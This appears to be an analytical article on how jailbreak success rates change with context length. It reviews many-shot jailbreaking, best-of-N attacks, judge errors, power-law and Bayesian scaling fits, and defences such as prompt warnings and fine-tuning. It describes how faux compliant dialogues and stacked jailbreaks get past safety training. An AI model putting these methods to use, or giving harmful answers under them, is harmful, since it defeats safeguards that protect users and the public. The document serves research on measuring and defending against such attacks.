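# How attack success and failure rates change with context length in language models

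## What is measured and what it means to extrapolate

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Some tokens are whole words and some are single characters. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb of 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens. The context length is the number of tokens in the text the model reads when it answers. As context length grows, models tend to become less reliable. They refuse fewer of the requests they should refuse, fail to resist more attacks and finish fewer tasks. How fast this happens depends a good deal on what fills the context, and measurements on short inputs may not predict it for long ones.

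### Context windows and refusals

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, these tokens include the standing instructions, every earlier message, any documents, results from software tools, and the model's reasoning and answer, as well as the user's latest question.

Context windows have grown quickly. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 accepted about 4,000 tokens in mid-2023, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted two million in May 2024, and Llama 4 Scout accepted ten million in April 2025. The leading models of late 2026 accept around one million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for a model released in September 2026, lists one million, and the third-party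 guide AI Toolbox reports 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 models. Smaller models often have smaller windows. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page, for example, lists up to 256,000. By Google's rule of thumb, a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words, or several long novels.

A model with a large context window may not be able to use all of it. Epoch AI also estimated the input length at which each model still reached 80% accuracy on two long-context benchmarks. The estimate was 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a ten-million-token window, and about 877,000 tokens for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a one-million-token window.

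Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Developers typically train the model on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning) and reward good replies while penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). A jailbreak is an input that gets past this training. Some products now have another layer of protection. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page describes separate safety classifiers that can decline a request, which Claude Mythos 5 lacks although it is otherwise equally capable. A refusal rate measured from outside therefore reflects the whole system, and it can change when the developer changes a classifier but not the model.

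### Attack success rates and their judges

The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. Researchers run the attack on a fixed set of harmful requests. If they try each request several times, they can calculate ASR in two ways, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives formulas for both. The average ASR is the share of all attempts that succeed, while ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. For example, if an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and the attack succeeds exactly once on 20 of them and never on the rest, the average ASR is 2% and ASR@10 is 20%.

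A judge labels each answer as a success or a failure. The judge is nearly always another model, since people are too slow to read thousands of answers, and the choice of judge can substantially change the reported ASR. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the job had a precision of 0.835 (the share of its positives that people agreed with) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of people's positives that it caught). Three general chat models, prompted to grade, had similar or better precision, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Reported ASR equals true ASR times recall divided by precision. On these answers, the classifier would therefore report an ASR about 17% above the true rate, and the chat model with the lowest recall would report less than a tenth of the true rate.

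Changing the judge can even reverse how models rank by ASR. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that reported ASR can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

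Judge errors that change with context length are a bigger problem than a steady bias because they distort the shape of the curve. A judge that misses the same fraction of successes at every length only lowers the curve. Errors could easily change with length. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* found that putting a single sentence of refusal in front of an otherwise harmful answer flipped the chat-model judges' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time. If long prompts change how a model phrases its compliance, the measured rate will change even if the true success rate doesn't.

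### Why fifty prompts are not many

Suppose an attack succeeds on 5 of 50 prompts. The observed rate is 10%, but another 50 prompts of the same kind would probably give a different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repetitions. The textbook method uses a normal approximation and gives 1.7% to 18.3% here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) showed by simulation that such intervals fail on small evaluations, and recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p from n prompts, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

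(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.1 and n = 50, the Wilson interval runs from 4.3% to 21.4%, so the true rate could be less than half the observed one or more than double it. If the same test at a longer context gave 10 successes out of 50, the interval would be 11.2% to 33.0%. The two ranges overlap, so the apparent doubling could well be noise. With zero successes out of 50, the textbook interval has no width, as if the attack could never work, while the Wilson interval runs up to 7.1%. None of these ranges accounts for the judge's mistakes, which add further uncertainty.

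### Negative log-likelihood

Success rates also fail to show changes in attacks that rarely work. If an attack's chance of success rises tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a test with 50 prompts will almost certainly record zero successes both times. Some researchers therefore compute the probability that the model gives to a specific harmful answer written in advance, instead of sampling answers. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of this probability. An NLL of 0.69 means one chance in two, 4.6 means one in 100, and 9.2 means one in 10,000, so a falling line on an NLL plot means the attack is getting stronger. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) uses NLL for most of its curves because it shows changes in small probabilities. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every developer provides, so the paper leaves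 out Google DeepMind's models.

NLL does not convert directly into a success rate, partly because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways and NLL covers only one of them. Anil and colleagues found NLLs in the hundreds for long written answers, which correspond to probabilities near zero. At the same prompt lengths, Claude 2.0 already gave harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of requests, depending on the category. The gap between the probability and the success rate mostly disappears for one-word answers such as "yes".

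Averaging the NLL can also hide a handful of requests on which the attack works half the time. If one request has a success probability of 50% and another has 0.01%, the average probability is 25%, but the average NLL is 4.95, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%.

### Power laws and floors

Many of the curves fitted to such data are power laws, y = C·n^(−α), where n is some measure of length, C is the value of y at n = 1, and α sets how steeply y falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line in log n and log y. Papers therefore plot these curves on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

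The data often level off, and researchers then add a floor term K to the power law, giving y = C·n^(−α) + K. y never drops below K, however large n becomes. The invented numbers below use C = 8 and α = 0.5, first without a floor and then with K = 1. If y is the NLL of a one-word harmful answer, the probability of that answer is e^(−y).

| n | y, no floor | Probability | y, floor K = 1 | Probability |
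|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 9 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% | 3 | 5.0% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% | 2 | 13.5% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 1.5 | 22.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 77.9% | 1.25 | 28.7% |

On ordinary axes, the curve without a floor drops steeply at first and then looks almost flat. It falls by 4 units between n = 1 and n = 4, but by only a quarter of a unit between n = 256 and n = 1,024. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line, because every fourfold increase in n halves y. The curve with a floor starts out nearly straight on those axes and then bends towards the horizontal. A floor under the NLL limits how effective the attack can become. In the example, the probability approaches 36.8% but never exceeds it, whereas without a floor it approaches 100%.

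### Four kinds of length, and attempts

Papers on this subject use "length" to mean at least four things: the number of shots, tokens, turns, or steps. Shots are worked question-and-answer pairs in the prompt. Their number is the n of many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. A token count includes all text. Turns are exchanges between a user and a model. Steps are the actions of an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results.

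The number of tokens in a context can vary independently of the number of turns or steps. A two-turn conversation with a long contract pasted into it may hold more tokens than a hundred turns of chat. An agent can run for thousands of steps without its context growing in proportion, because features such as Anthropic's "compaction" replace the earlier part of a conversation with a summary so that work can continue past the context window. In some experiments, however, these quantities rise together and the data cannot separate their effects. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) lengthened its prompts by adding up to 511 worked examples, so a curve fitted to its results reflects both the number of tokens and the number of examples. It would be risky to apply that curve to a long prompt with no examples.

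The number of attempts is a separate quantity. It measures exposure, meaning how many chances the model had to fail, and each chance can be a short, fresh prompt. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent randomly altered versions of 159 harmful requests to several models, keeping the context short throughout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000. They label all of these rates "ASR"; in the terms used above, they are ASR@N. More attempts also give the judge more chances to err. A judge that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over a thousand attempts at a single request, which is why Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand.

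For agents, the natural quantity to measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is a constant 1% per step, an agent gets through 100 steps without failing about 37% of the time.

### The held-out test

Interpolating means using a fitted curve between the shortest and longest inputs measured, and extrapolating means using it beyond them. The longest attack prompts that Anil and colleagues tested were nearly 70,000 tokens, so a claim about the same attack filling a million-token window extrapolates to about fourteen times that length.

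A close fit is weak evidence that such a claim is safe. If only the first three values in the table's floor column (9, 5 and 3) were known, a pure power law would fit them to within 3%, and with any realistic amount of noise nobody would suspect a floor. Extending that fit to n = 1,024 would give y = 0.57 and a probability of 57%, but the correct probability is 29%. The short inputs do not contain enough information to distinguish the two curves.

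A fair test of extrapolation is to fit the curve to short inputs only, record its predictions for longer ones, and then measure the actual rates at those lengths. Holding out random points is not enough, because most of them will lie between points used in the fit. The form of the curve should also be fixed before the long inputs are measured. Otherwise those results influence the choice and no longer count as unseen.

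Montgomery and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ordinary tasks. They used versions of the Llama 2 models with windows of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens and modelled task performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a function of training compute, prompt length and window size. Prompt length and window size have separate terms in the formula because performance collapses when a prompt is longer than the window. They then refitted the curves without any context over 10,000 tokens and compared the predictions with the results they had left out. The average error was 0.017 on arithmetic (0.010 when the fit included all the data), 0.067 on common-sense questions (0.037) and 0.006 on translation (0.007).

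That is a good result, but the test was probably easier than it looks. Most of the benefit came from the first few examples, after which performance levelled off, and a plateau is much easier to predict than a rate that is still climbing. The models are also small and old by current standards. Montgomery and colleagues caution that their formula's assumptions may not hold under adversarial attacks, and they name many-shot jailbreaking.

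## Many-shot jailbreaking and its power law

Much of the research on attacks and context length starts from *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. Anil and colleagues filled a model's context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, measured how the model's answers changed as they added examples, and fitted a power law to the results. They argued that the law can be used to forecast how long a prompt an attack needs. The law fits some of their data well, but it does not describe the success rate, and they report no test of whether a fit to short prompts predicts the results for longer ones.

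### The attack and its success rates

The attacker writes one long prompt that looks like a conversation. In it, a user asks up to several hundred questions that a safety-trained model would refuse, and an assistant answers them all. The prompt ends with the attacker's real request. Anil and colleagues generated the example answers with a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not trained for safety, and then shuffled the examples. The basic version of the attack requires API access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users write the assistant's side of a conversation.

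The experiments used three datasets. One held about 10,000 malicious questions in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. Another held yes/no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third held 568 harmless questions, and the attack succeeded if the model insulted the user. Most tests ran on Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B on the psychopathy questions, and about 128 shots made all five models give the psychopathic answer almost every time. With the harmless questions, the attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 passed 50% at around 8 shots and 90% at 256.

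The malicious questions held out for longer. With four shots or fewer, the success rate on Claude 2.0 never rose above 0.78% in any category. The rates for longer prompts, in per cent, were:

| Shots | Deception | Regulated goods | Discrimination | Violent or hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 5.86 | 0.39 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 18.36 | 11.72 | 8.20 | 3.91 |
| 64 | 36.72 | 31.25 | 33.20 | 13.67 |
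| 128 | 51.17 | 39.84 | 64.45 | 28.91 |
| 205 | 72.66 | 57.42 | 67.58 | 39.06 |

The judge was Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about a dozen labelled examples. It agreed with human labels on roughly 98% of 2,000 test answers. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/256, so each was probably measured on 256 prompts. If so, the 95% Wilson interval for deception runs from 3.6% to 9.4% at 16 shots and from 66.9% to 77.8% at 205. The final questions were the same at every length, so the rise from row to row is more trustworthy than the separate intervals would suggest. Anil and colleagues gave no error bars because they considered trends across many datasets more important than precise numbers on one. They released neither code nor data, because both were proprietary.

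A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviours. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests, as judged by GPT-4. The best attack in HarmBench's own tests on Claude 2.0 had a 2% success rate.

The examples don't have to match the subject of the final request. For a request about deception, the attack worked about as well with examples from all the other categories as with examples about deception, but it failed when all the examples were about discrimination. So the variety of the examples matters as well as their number.

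### The fitted law

The law that Anil and colleagues fitted is

−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K.

The left side is the NLL averaged over requests, and C, α and K are the height, steepness and floor described earlier.

The best evidence for the power law comes from the yes/no personality questions. The NLL there falls so far that the plot's axis runs from 10 down to 0.001, and after the first few shots the points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Anil and colleagues found similar lines when they gave the underlying model worked examples from six harmless datasets, including trivia and logic questions. They concluded that the attack probably works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, removing the vulnerability without damaging a useful ability would be difficult.

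It is less clear why in-context learning should follow this curve. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) treats the examples as Bayesian evidence that accumulates in favour of a harmful mode of behaviour. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that repeating one safe example many times can also jailbreak Llama models, so context length alone may explain part of the effect.

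Anil and colleagues offer a toy model of their own. In it, one attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier in the text) averages over all the examples, and the rest of the model acts on that average. As examples accumulate, the average stabilizes, and the expected success rate approaches a limit, with the remaining gap proportional to 1/n. The toy model predicts ASR itself, so it can be tested against the table. A curve of this form through the deception rates at 64 and 205 shots has a plausible limit of 89% but gives a negative success rate at 32 shots. The toy model could still be right for longer prompts, since its derivation holds only for large n.

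The paper's appendix also gives an alternative to the power law, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is an additional fitted parameter. The power law wrongly predicts an infinite NLL at zero shots, while the alternative stays finite there and fits the data more closely when n is small. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that it may fit better only because of the extra parameter. The two forms have the same shape at large n, but fitting them to results from the same short prompts can give different estimates of α and therefore different forecasts.

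### Why the law does not forecast success rates

The NLL is a good guide to the success rate for one-word answers but not for long ones. Suppose a harmful answer is 250 tokens long and a model that always complies gives each token a probability of 20%. The NLL of the whole answer is then about 400, even though the model never refuses, because it would word its answer differently.

The NLL of any particular harmful answer splits exactly into two parts:

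−log P(text) = −log P(compliance) − log P(text | compliance).

The first part of the negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on how likely the model is to comply at all, and the second on how likely it is to use this particular wording if it does. Only the first part is related to the attack success rate (ASR). In the deception category, the ASR rose from 0.39% at one shot to 36.72% at 64 shots. If all requests were equally likely to succeed, the first part would have fallen from 5.5 to 1.0. The NLLs that Anil and colleagues plotted for the malicious questions lie between about 400 and 560, so a fall of 4.5 is around 1% of the total and would barely show on the plot.

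Most of the visible decline in those curves therefore probably comes from the second part, because more examples help the model predict how the example answers are worded. A few requests that the model is very unlikely to comply with could make the average of the first part fall by more than 4.5, but the chance of compliance would have to be extremely small for these requests to dominate a total in the hundreds.

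Another problem is that many curves look alike over such a narrow range. Suppose the NLL fell from 560 at one shot to 400 at 64 shots, the full range of the plot. At 8 shots, a power law with no floor would give 473, a straight line against log n would give 480, and a power law with a floor of 300 would give 461. Without error bars, nobody could choose between these with confidence. The fitted exponent would be 0.08 without the floor and 0.23 with it, so it depends on an assumption about the NLL at prompts far longer than any in the data.

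At 2,000 shots, the three curves give NLLs of 303, 268 and 345. These correspond to probabilities of practically zero, yet the measured attack success rate (ASR) was already 73% at 205 shots. Forecasting ASR on long answers therefore requires fitting a curve directly to ASR.

### Three curves through two points

The deception rates allow a small test of how well that works. Suppose only the rates at 16 and 64 shots were known. Two points are enough to fix a curve with two parameters, and at least three such curves are reasonable candidates:

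- a power law in the success rate, ASR = 0.0015·n^1.32;
- a power law in the negative logarithm of the success rate, −ln ASR = 22.8·n^(−0.75), which is the published form with no floor, applied as if every answer were a single word;
- a logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of shots, ln(ASR/(1 − ASR)) = −7.24 + 1.61·ln n, which is S-shaped and cannot leave the range from 0% to 100%.

| Shots | Measured | Power law in ASR | Power law in −ln ASR | Logistic |
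|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (used in fit) | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 32 | 18.4% | 14.7% | 18.5% | 16.0% |
| 64 (used in fit) | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| 128 | 51.2% | 92% | 55% | 64% |
| 205 | 72.7% | 171% | 66% | 79% |
| 2,000 | not tested | impossible | 93% | 99% |

At 32 shots, which lies between the two fitted points, all three curves are within four percentage points of the measured rate. At 205 shots, the first curve predicts a success rate of 171%. The other two are off by similar amounts, one too high and one too low.

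This comparison is not enough to choose between the two curves. The curve in −ln ASR does better at 128 shots, but the rates it starts from are uncertain. Varying the 16-shot rate across its Wilson interval gives 205-shot predictions of 61% to 69% for the power law in −ln ASR and 71% to 85% for the logistic curve. Both ranges overlap the interval around the measured value.

A prompt with 2,000 examples would fit into the largest context windows of late 2026. The longest prompts in the experiment held 205 examples in nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens per example, and at that rate 2,000 examples would take up 680,000 tokens. At that length, the two surviving curves give attack success rates of 93% and 99%. The difference is large for a defender, because the corresponding refusal rates, 7.3% and 0.7%, differ by a factor of about eleven.

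### Intercept and exponent

Anil and colleagues also used the law to compare defences, and this has probably influenced later work more than the forecasts have. A defence can raise the intercept, C, which shifts the whole curve up and weakens attacks of every length. Or it can reduce the exponent, α, so that additional examples help the attacker less.

These have very different effects on the number of shots an attacker needs. Ignore the floor and suppose the attack works once the NLL falls to some target y*. Solving the law for n gives

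n* = (C/y*)^(1/α).

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.2, so 1/α is 5. Doubling C then multiplies n* by 2⁵, or 32, so an attack that needed 100 shots now needs 3,200. This is a big improvement, but the attack still works for anyone who can use a long enough prompt. Halving α to 0.1 instead, with C unchanged, raises the power in the formula from 5 to 10. This squares n*, so the attacker needs 10,000 shots. If α falls to zero, extra examples have no effect.

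A higher intercept may be enough to block the attack in practice if the context window is limited. At 340 tokens each, 3,200 examples come to about 1.1 million tokens, slightly more than the leading models accept. But attackers can lower the intercept again. Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompts with another known jailbreak, which tells the model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase, and success rose at every length they tested. In the invented example, a second jailbreak that halves C reduces the number of shots needed from 3,200 back to 100.

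When Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the intercept also changed, but the slope stayed roughly the same. The slope did vary with model size. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, so they learned faster from the examples and needed fewer.

### Training that delays the attack

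Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not lower the exponent in either case.

Anil and colleagues then trained models against the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they built prompts of one to ten shots from every combination of harmful and harmless questions and answers, each with a harmless final answer. They tested the result on prompts of up to 30 shots. The model became less likely to give a harmful answer when it saw few or no examples, but the curve fell about as steeply as before. Reinforcement learning on attacks of up to ten shots, with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, had the same result. In the announcement of the paper, they wrote that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak", since the model still gave harmful answers after enough examples.

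The conclusion is plausible, but the published curves are weaker evidence for it than they appear. They show the NLL of whole written answers, with values in the hundreds. If most of the decline comes from the model learning the wording of the examples, the slope could persist after training even if more examples no longer weakened the model's refusals. The announcement's statement that harmful answers eventually appeared is more direct evidence, but it comes without rates. Training also used only 10 shots and testing only 30, so the results are limited evidence of what training on 200 shots would do.

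### Warnings and refusals added to the prompt

Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. Anil and colleagues put a warning before the attack, telling Claude 2.0 that the next question might try to trick it, and a short reminder after the attack. At 205 shots, this cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, while putting 20 examples of refusals before the attack only cut it to 54%. With the warning and reminder, the rate stayed low at every length from 8 shots upwards.

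The paper's main text attributes these figures to the deception category, but its appendix attributes them to 256 questions from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended rate of 61% is closer to the 205-shot average across the categories (59%) than to the rate for deception (73%).

The position of the added text may explain why one defence worked and the other hardly did. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a single example of a refusal to 32-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.5% without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the attacker's question. With the refusal at the end, the rate stayed at about that level up to 256 shots,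 and scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

Their explanation is that each harmful example acts on the model like a small step of harmful fine-tuning, and the refusal acts like a step in the other direction. They measured the model's internal activations and found a steady drift as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. But the mathematical argument relies on a first-order approximation, so it is better seen as an analogy with some support than as a proof. Neither paper tested its defence against an attacker who knew about it and wrote examples to counteract it.

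### A replication that flattened the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about training. Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper, so this is not a fully independent check. The study used Llama 3.1 8B with an 8,192-token window, which fit up to 48 examples, and found the same power-law relationship between shots and NLL in the untrained model.

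They tried two defences. Input sanitisation strips out the special markers that identify the speaker, so the attacker has to invent substitutes. Fine-tuning used about 4,000 examples, a mixture of normal conversations, simple pattern-learning tasks and many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of the attacks used invented speaker labels.

Fine-tuning flattened the curve. On the insults dataset, the slope went from −0.013 to +0.001, so extra examples no longer made an insult more likely. The slope also became slightly positive on two sets of harmful questions not used in training, but it stayed negative, at −0.011, on the set that was used.

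The NLL curves alone do not show how the model's behaviour changed, but two other language models also rated its answers at the full 48 shots. Before fine-tuning, they rated 54% to 56% of answers appropriate on the main set of harmful questions and 3% to 4% on insults. After fine-tuning, they rated 97% to 100% appropriate on both. The model did not start refusing more harmless requests, and it could still learn a new task from examples in its prompt.

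Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from that of Anil and colleagues because they included attacks with invented labels in the training data. Without those, they say, the model did not generalise beyond its training set. The choice of test lengths may matter as much. Their training attacks ran from 8 to 49 shots for harmful questions and up to 65 for insults, and they tested on up to 48, which is within the training range. Anil and colleagues had tested at up to three times the training length. The later result shows that training can flatten the curve over the lengths it covers, but not what happens at longer ones.

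On the main set of harmful questions, jailbreaks seemed to begin when the average NLL per token fell to about 1. Extrapolating from the fine-tuned model's slope, they estimated that it would reach that level at around 2⁸, or 256, shots, which would take some 32,000 tokens. They did not test this because it was four times their context window. Given the confidence interval on the slope and the rounding in the published figures, the estimate could be anywhere from about 180 to 700 shots.

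### Newer models

Meta had already claimed in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that safety training of this kind effectively neutralised the effect of longer attacks, even at 256 shots. Later results on Llama 3.1 8B seem to conflict with that claim. Ackerman and Panickssery got harmful answers to almost half of one set of questions with 48 shots, and Chen and colleagues reached 63.5%. However, Meta used different prompts and judges, and its claim may hold better for its larger models.

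Chen and colleagues found much lower rates on several commercial models. Under 32-shot attacks on HarmBench, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.2% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 10.5%. At 256 shots, the rate was 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Success on these last two still rose with the number of examples, but stayed far below the levels of Claude 2.0. On Llama 3.1 8B, success peaked at 64 shots, which a pure power law cannot reproduce because it never changes direction. The figures need some caution because the paper gives two 32-shot rates for Qwen2.5 7B, another small open model: 39.5% in its main results and 22.0% where it discusses longer attacks.

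For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, attack success also depends on the amount of reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with many-shot prompts, varying both the prompt length and how much the models reasoned. Some of the tasks were arithmetic problems, where the attacker's examples all showed a wrong answer, such as 42. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed attack length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. A curve that plots success against only the number of shots would therefore be incomplete for such a model.

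The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time at every length on requests for harmful information. When Zaremba and colleagues rephrased the requests in the past tense, the success rate reached up to 25%, and more reasoning did not clearly lower it. They attributed this to ambiguity, since it is often hard to tell whether an answer about how people did something in the past breaks the rules.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 73% for Claude 2.0, because the requests and judges all differ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks in less common languages had an average success rate of 96.0% with a keyword-matching judge and 2.7% with a language model as judge.

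The available results for 2026 models are harder to connect to a curve. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) groups its success rates by type of attack. Single persuasion attempts without feedback succeeded 0.42% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, so the newer version of Fable was weaker on this measure. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". That is encouraging, but a comparison between two models does not give the slope of either one's curve. To show the slope, a developer would have to publish success rates at several numbers of shots, using the same requests and judge throughout.

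## A Bayesian law tested on lengths it was not fitted to

Anil and colleagues fitted a power law mainly because their data looked straight on logarithmic axes. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) instead worked out the curve that should result if a model treats the examples in its prompt as evidence about which task it is doing. They also fitted several laws to the beginning of each curve and checked the predictions for the rest. The Bayesian law had the smallest error only on small models trained on artificial data, when the fit used very little of the curve.

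### Deriving the law

Suppose a model has learned two tasks from its training text. In the harmful task, an assistant answers dangerous questions, and in the safe task it refuses them. A prompt full of compliant answers is evidence for the harmful task. The simplest form of the law uses these quantities:

- the priors ρ₊ and ρ₋, which are the weights on the harmful and safe tasks before any examples and add up to 1;
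- the per-example probabilities P₊ and P₋, which are the chances of a compliant answer under the harmful task and the safe task;
- the efficiency coefficient K, which sets how much evidence one example carries.

Leave K aside at first. The probability of n compliant answers in a row is P₊ⁿ under the harmful task and P₋ⁿ under the safe one. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by its prior and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The weight on the harmful task becomes

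w = ρ₊P₊ⁿ / (ρ₊P₊ⁿ + ρ₋P₋ⁿ).

The chance that the next answer also complies is the weighted average wP₊ + (1 − w)P₋. Substituting for w gives

p(n) = (ρ₊P₊ⁿ⁺¹ + ρ₋P₋ⁿ⁺¹) / (ρ₊P₊ⁿ + ρ₋P₋ⁿ).

Real examples contain many tokens, and some are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore replace n with Kn, so the exponents become Kn + 1 and Kn. If K is 0.1, ten real examples carry as much evidence as one idealised example.

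Under the law, the odds of the harmful task start at ρ₊/ρ₋, and each example multiplies them by the same likelihood ratio, R = (P₊/P₋)^K. With P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.01 and K = 0.0405, R is 1.2. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the chance of a compliant answer is about 1% with no examples, 4% after 20, 46% after 38 and 88% after 60. This chance follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at P₊.

The derivation assumes that all examples are equally informative and that they change only the weights on the two tasks, not what the model has learned about either task. Arora and colleagues also gave a general version that allows any number of tasks. Because it has many parameters that cannot be observed directly in the data, they set some of them equal.

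### Predicting a curve from its first 5%

The extrapolation test used small models trained from scratch on strings of symbols. Five hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with an unobserved state, generated the strings in equal proportions. Each process counts as a task, so each task had a true prior of 20%. Models with one or two layers did not learn from examples in the prompt, so the results cover only models with 3 to 16 layers (22 to 114 million parameters).

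Each prompt was a series of short strings from one process, and the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct last symbol of each string. They then fitted four laws to the first 5% of each curve. The training sequences were 1,024 tokens long. If the test prompts were the same length, the first 5% covered about 13 of the shortest strings or four or five of the longest.

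The table gives the normalised error, the root-mean-square error divided by the average of the measured probabilities. An error of 0.05 means the predictions typically miss by 5% of that average. The "bounded" law is Anil and colleagues' variant that stays finite at zero shots, and the logistic law is S-shaped in the logarithm of n. The rows for 10%, 20% and 50% are averages of the published results for the five model sizes.

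| Share of curve used in fit | Bayesian | Power | Logistic | Bounded power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0493 | 0.0621 | 0.0814 | 0.1138 |
| 10% | 0.0439 | 0.0415 | 0.0611 | 0.0572 |
| 20% | 0.0347 | 0.0342 | 0.0354 | 0.0356 |
| 50% | 0.0295 | 0.0288 | 0.0286 | 0.0287 |
| 100% (nothing held out) | 0.0279 | 0.0274 | 0.0268 | 0.0272 |

When fitted to 5% of the curve, the Bayesian law had the smallest error at every model size. The ranking was the same in a second set of models, all trained for the same number of steps. But when fitted to 10% of the curve, the Bayesian law was no longer more accurate than the power law, and with half the curve, all the laws were about equally accurate.

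A law's fit to the complete curves was a poor guide to how well it forecast in the 5% test. The Bayesian law fitted the complete curves slightly worse than the other laws but had the best forecasts in the 5% test. Removing its forced equalities added parameters, which improved the fit but made the forecasts worse. This version's error was 0.0269 on the complete curves, about as low as any law's, and 0.1820 in the 5% test, the highest of all.

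This test also favoured the Bayesian law, because the training data came from a mixture of a few distinct tasks. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should have been. Natural text has no such tidy structure, and safety training may also change the curve. When Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the small models to favour one of the five processes, every law fitted worse. With the most supervised fine-tuning, all four laws had errors of about 0.11 even on complete curves. The researchers did not repeat the extrapolation test on these models.

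### Seven real models, without the end of the window

Arora and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tasks were two reasoning benchmarks, three sets of yes/no personality questions and a set of many-shot jailbreaks built from HarmBench. For each model and task, they made 50 different prompts, each filling the context window with examples.

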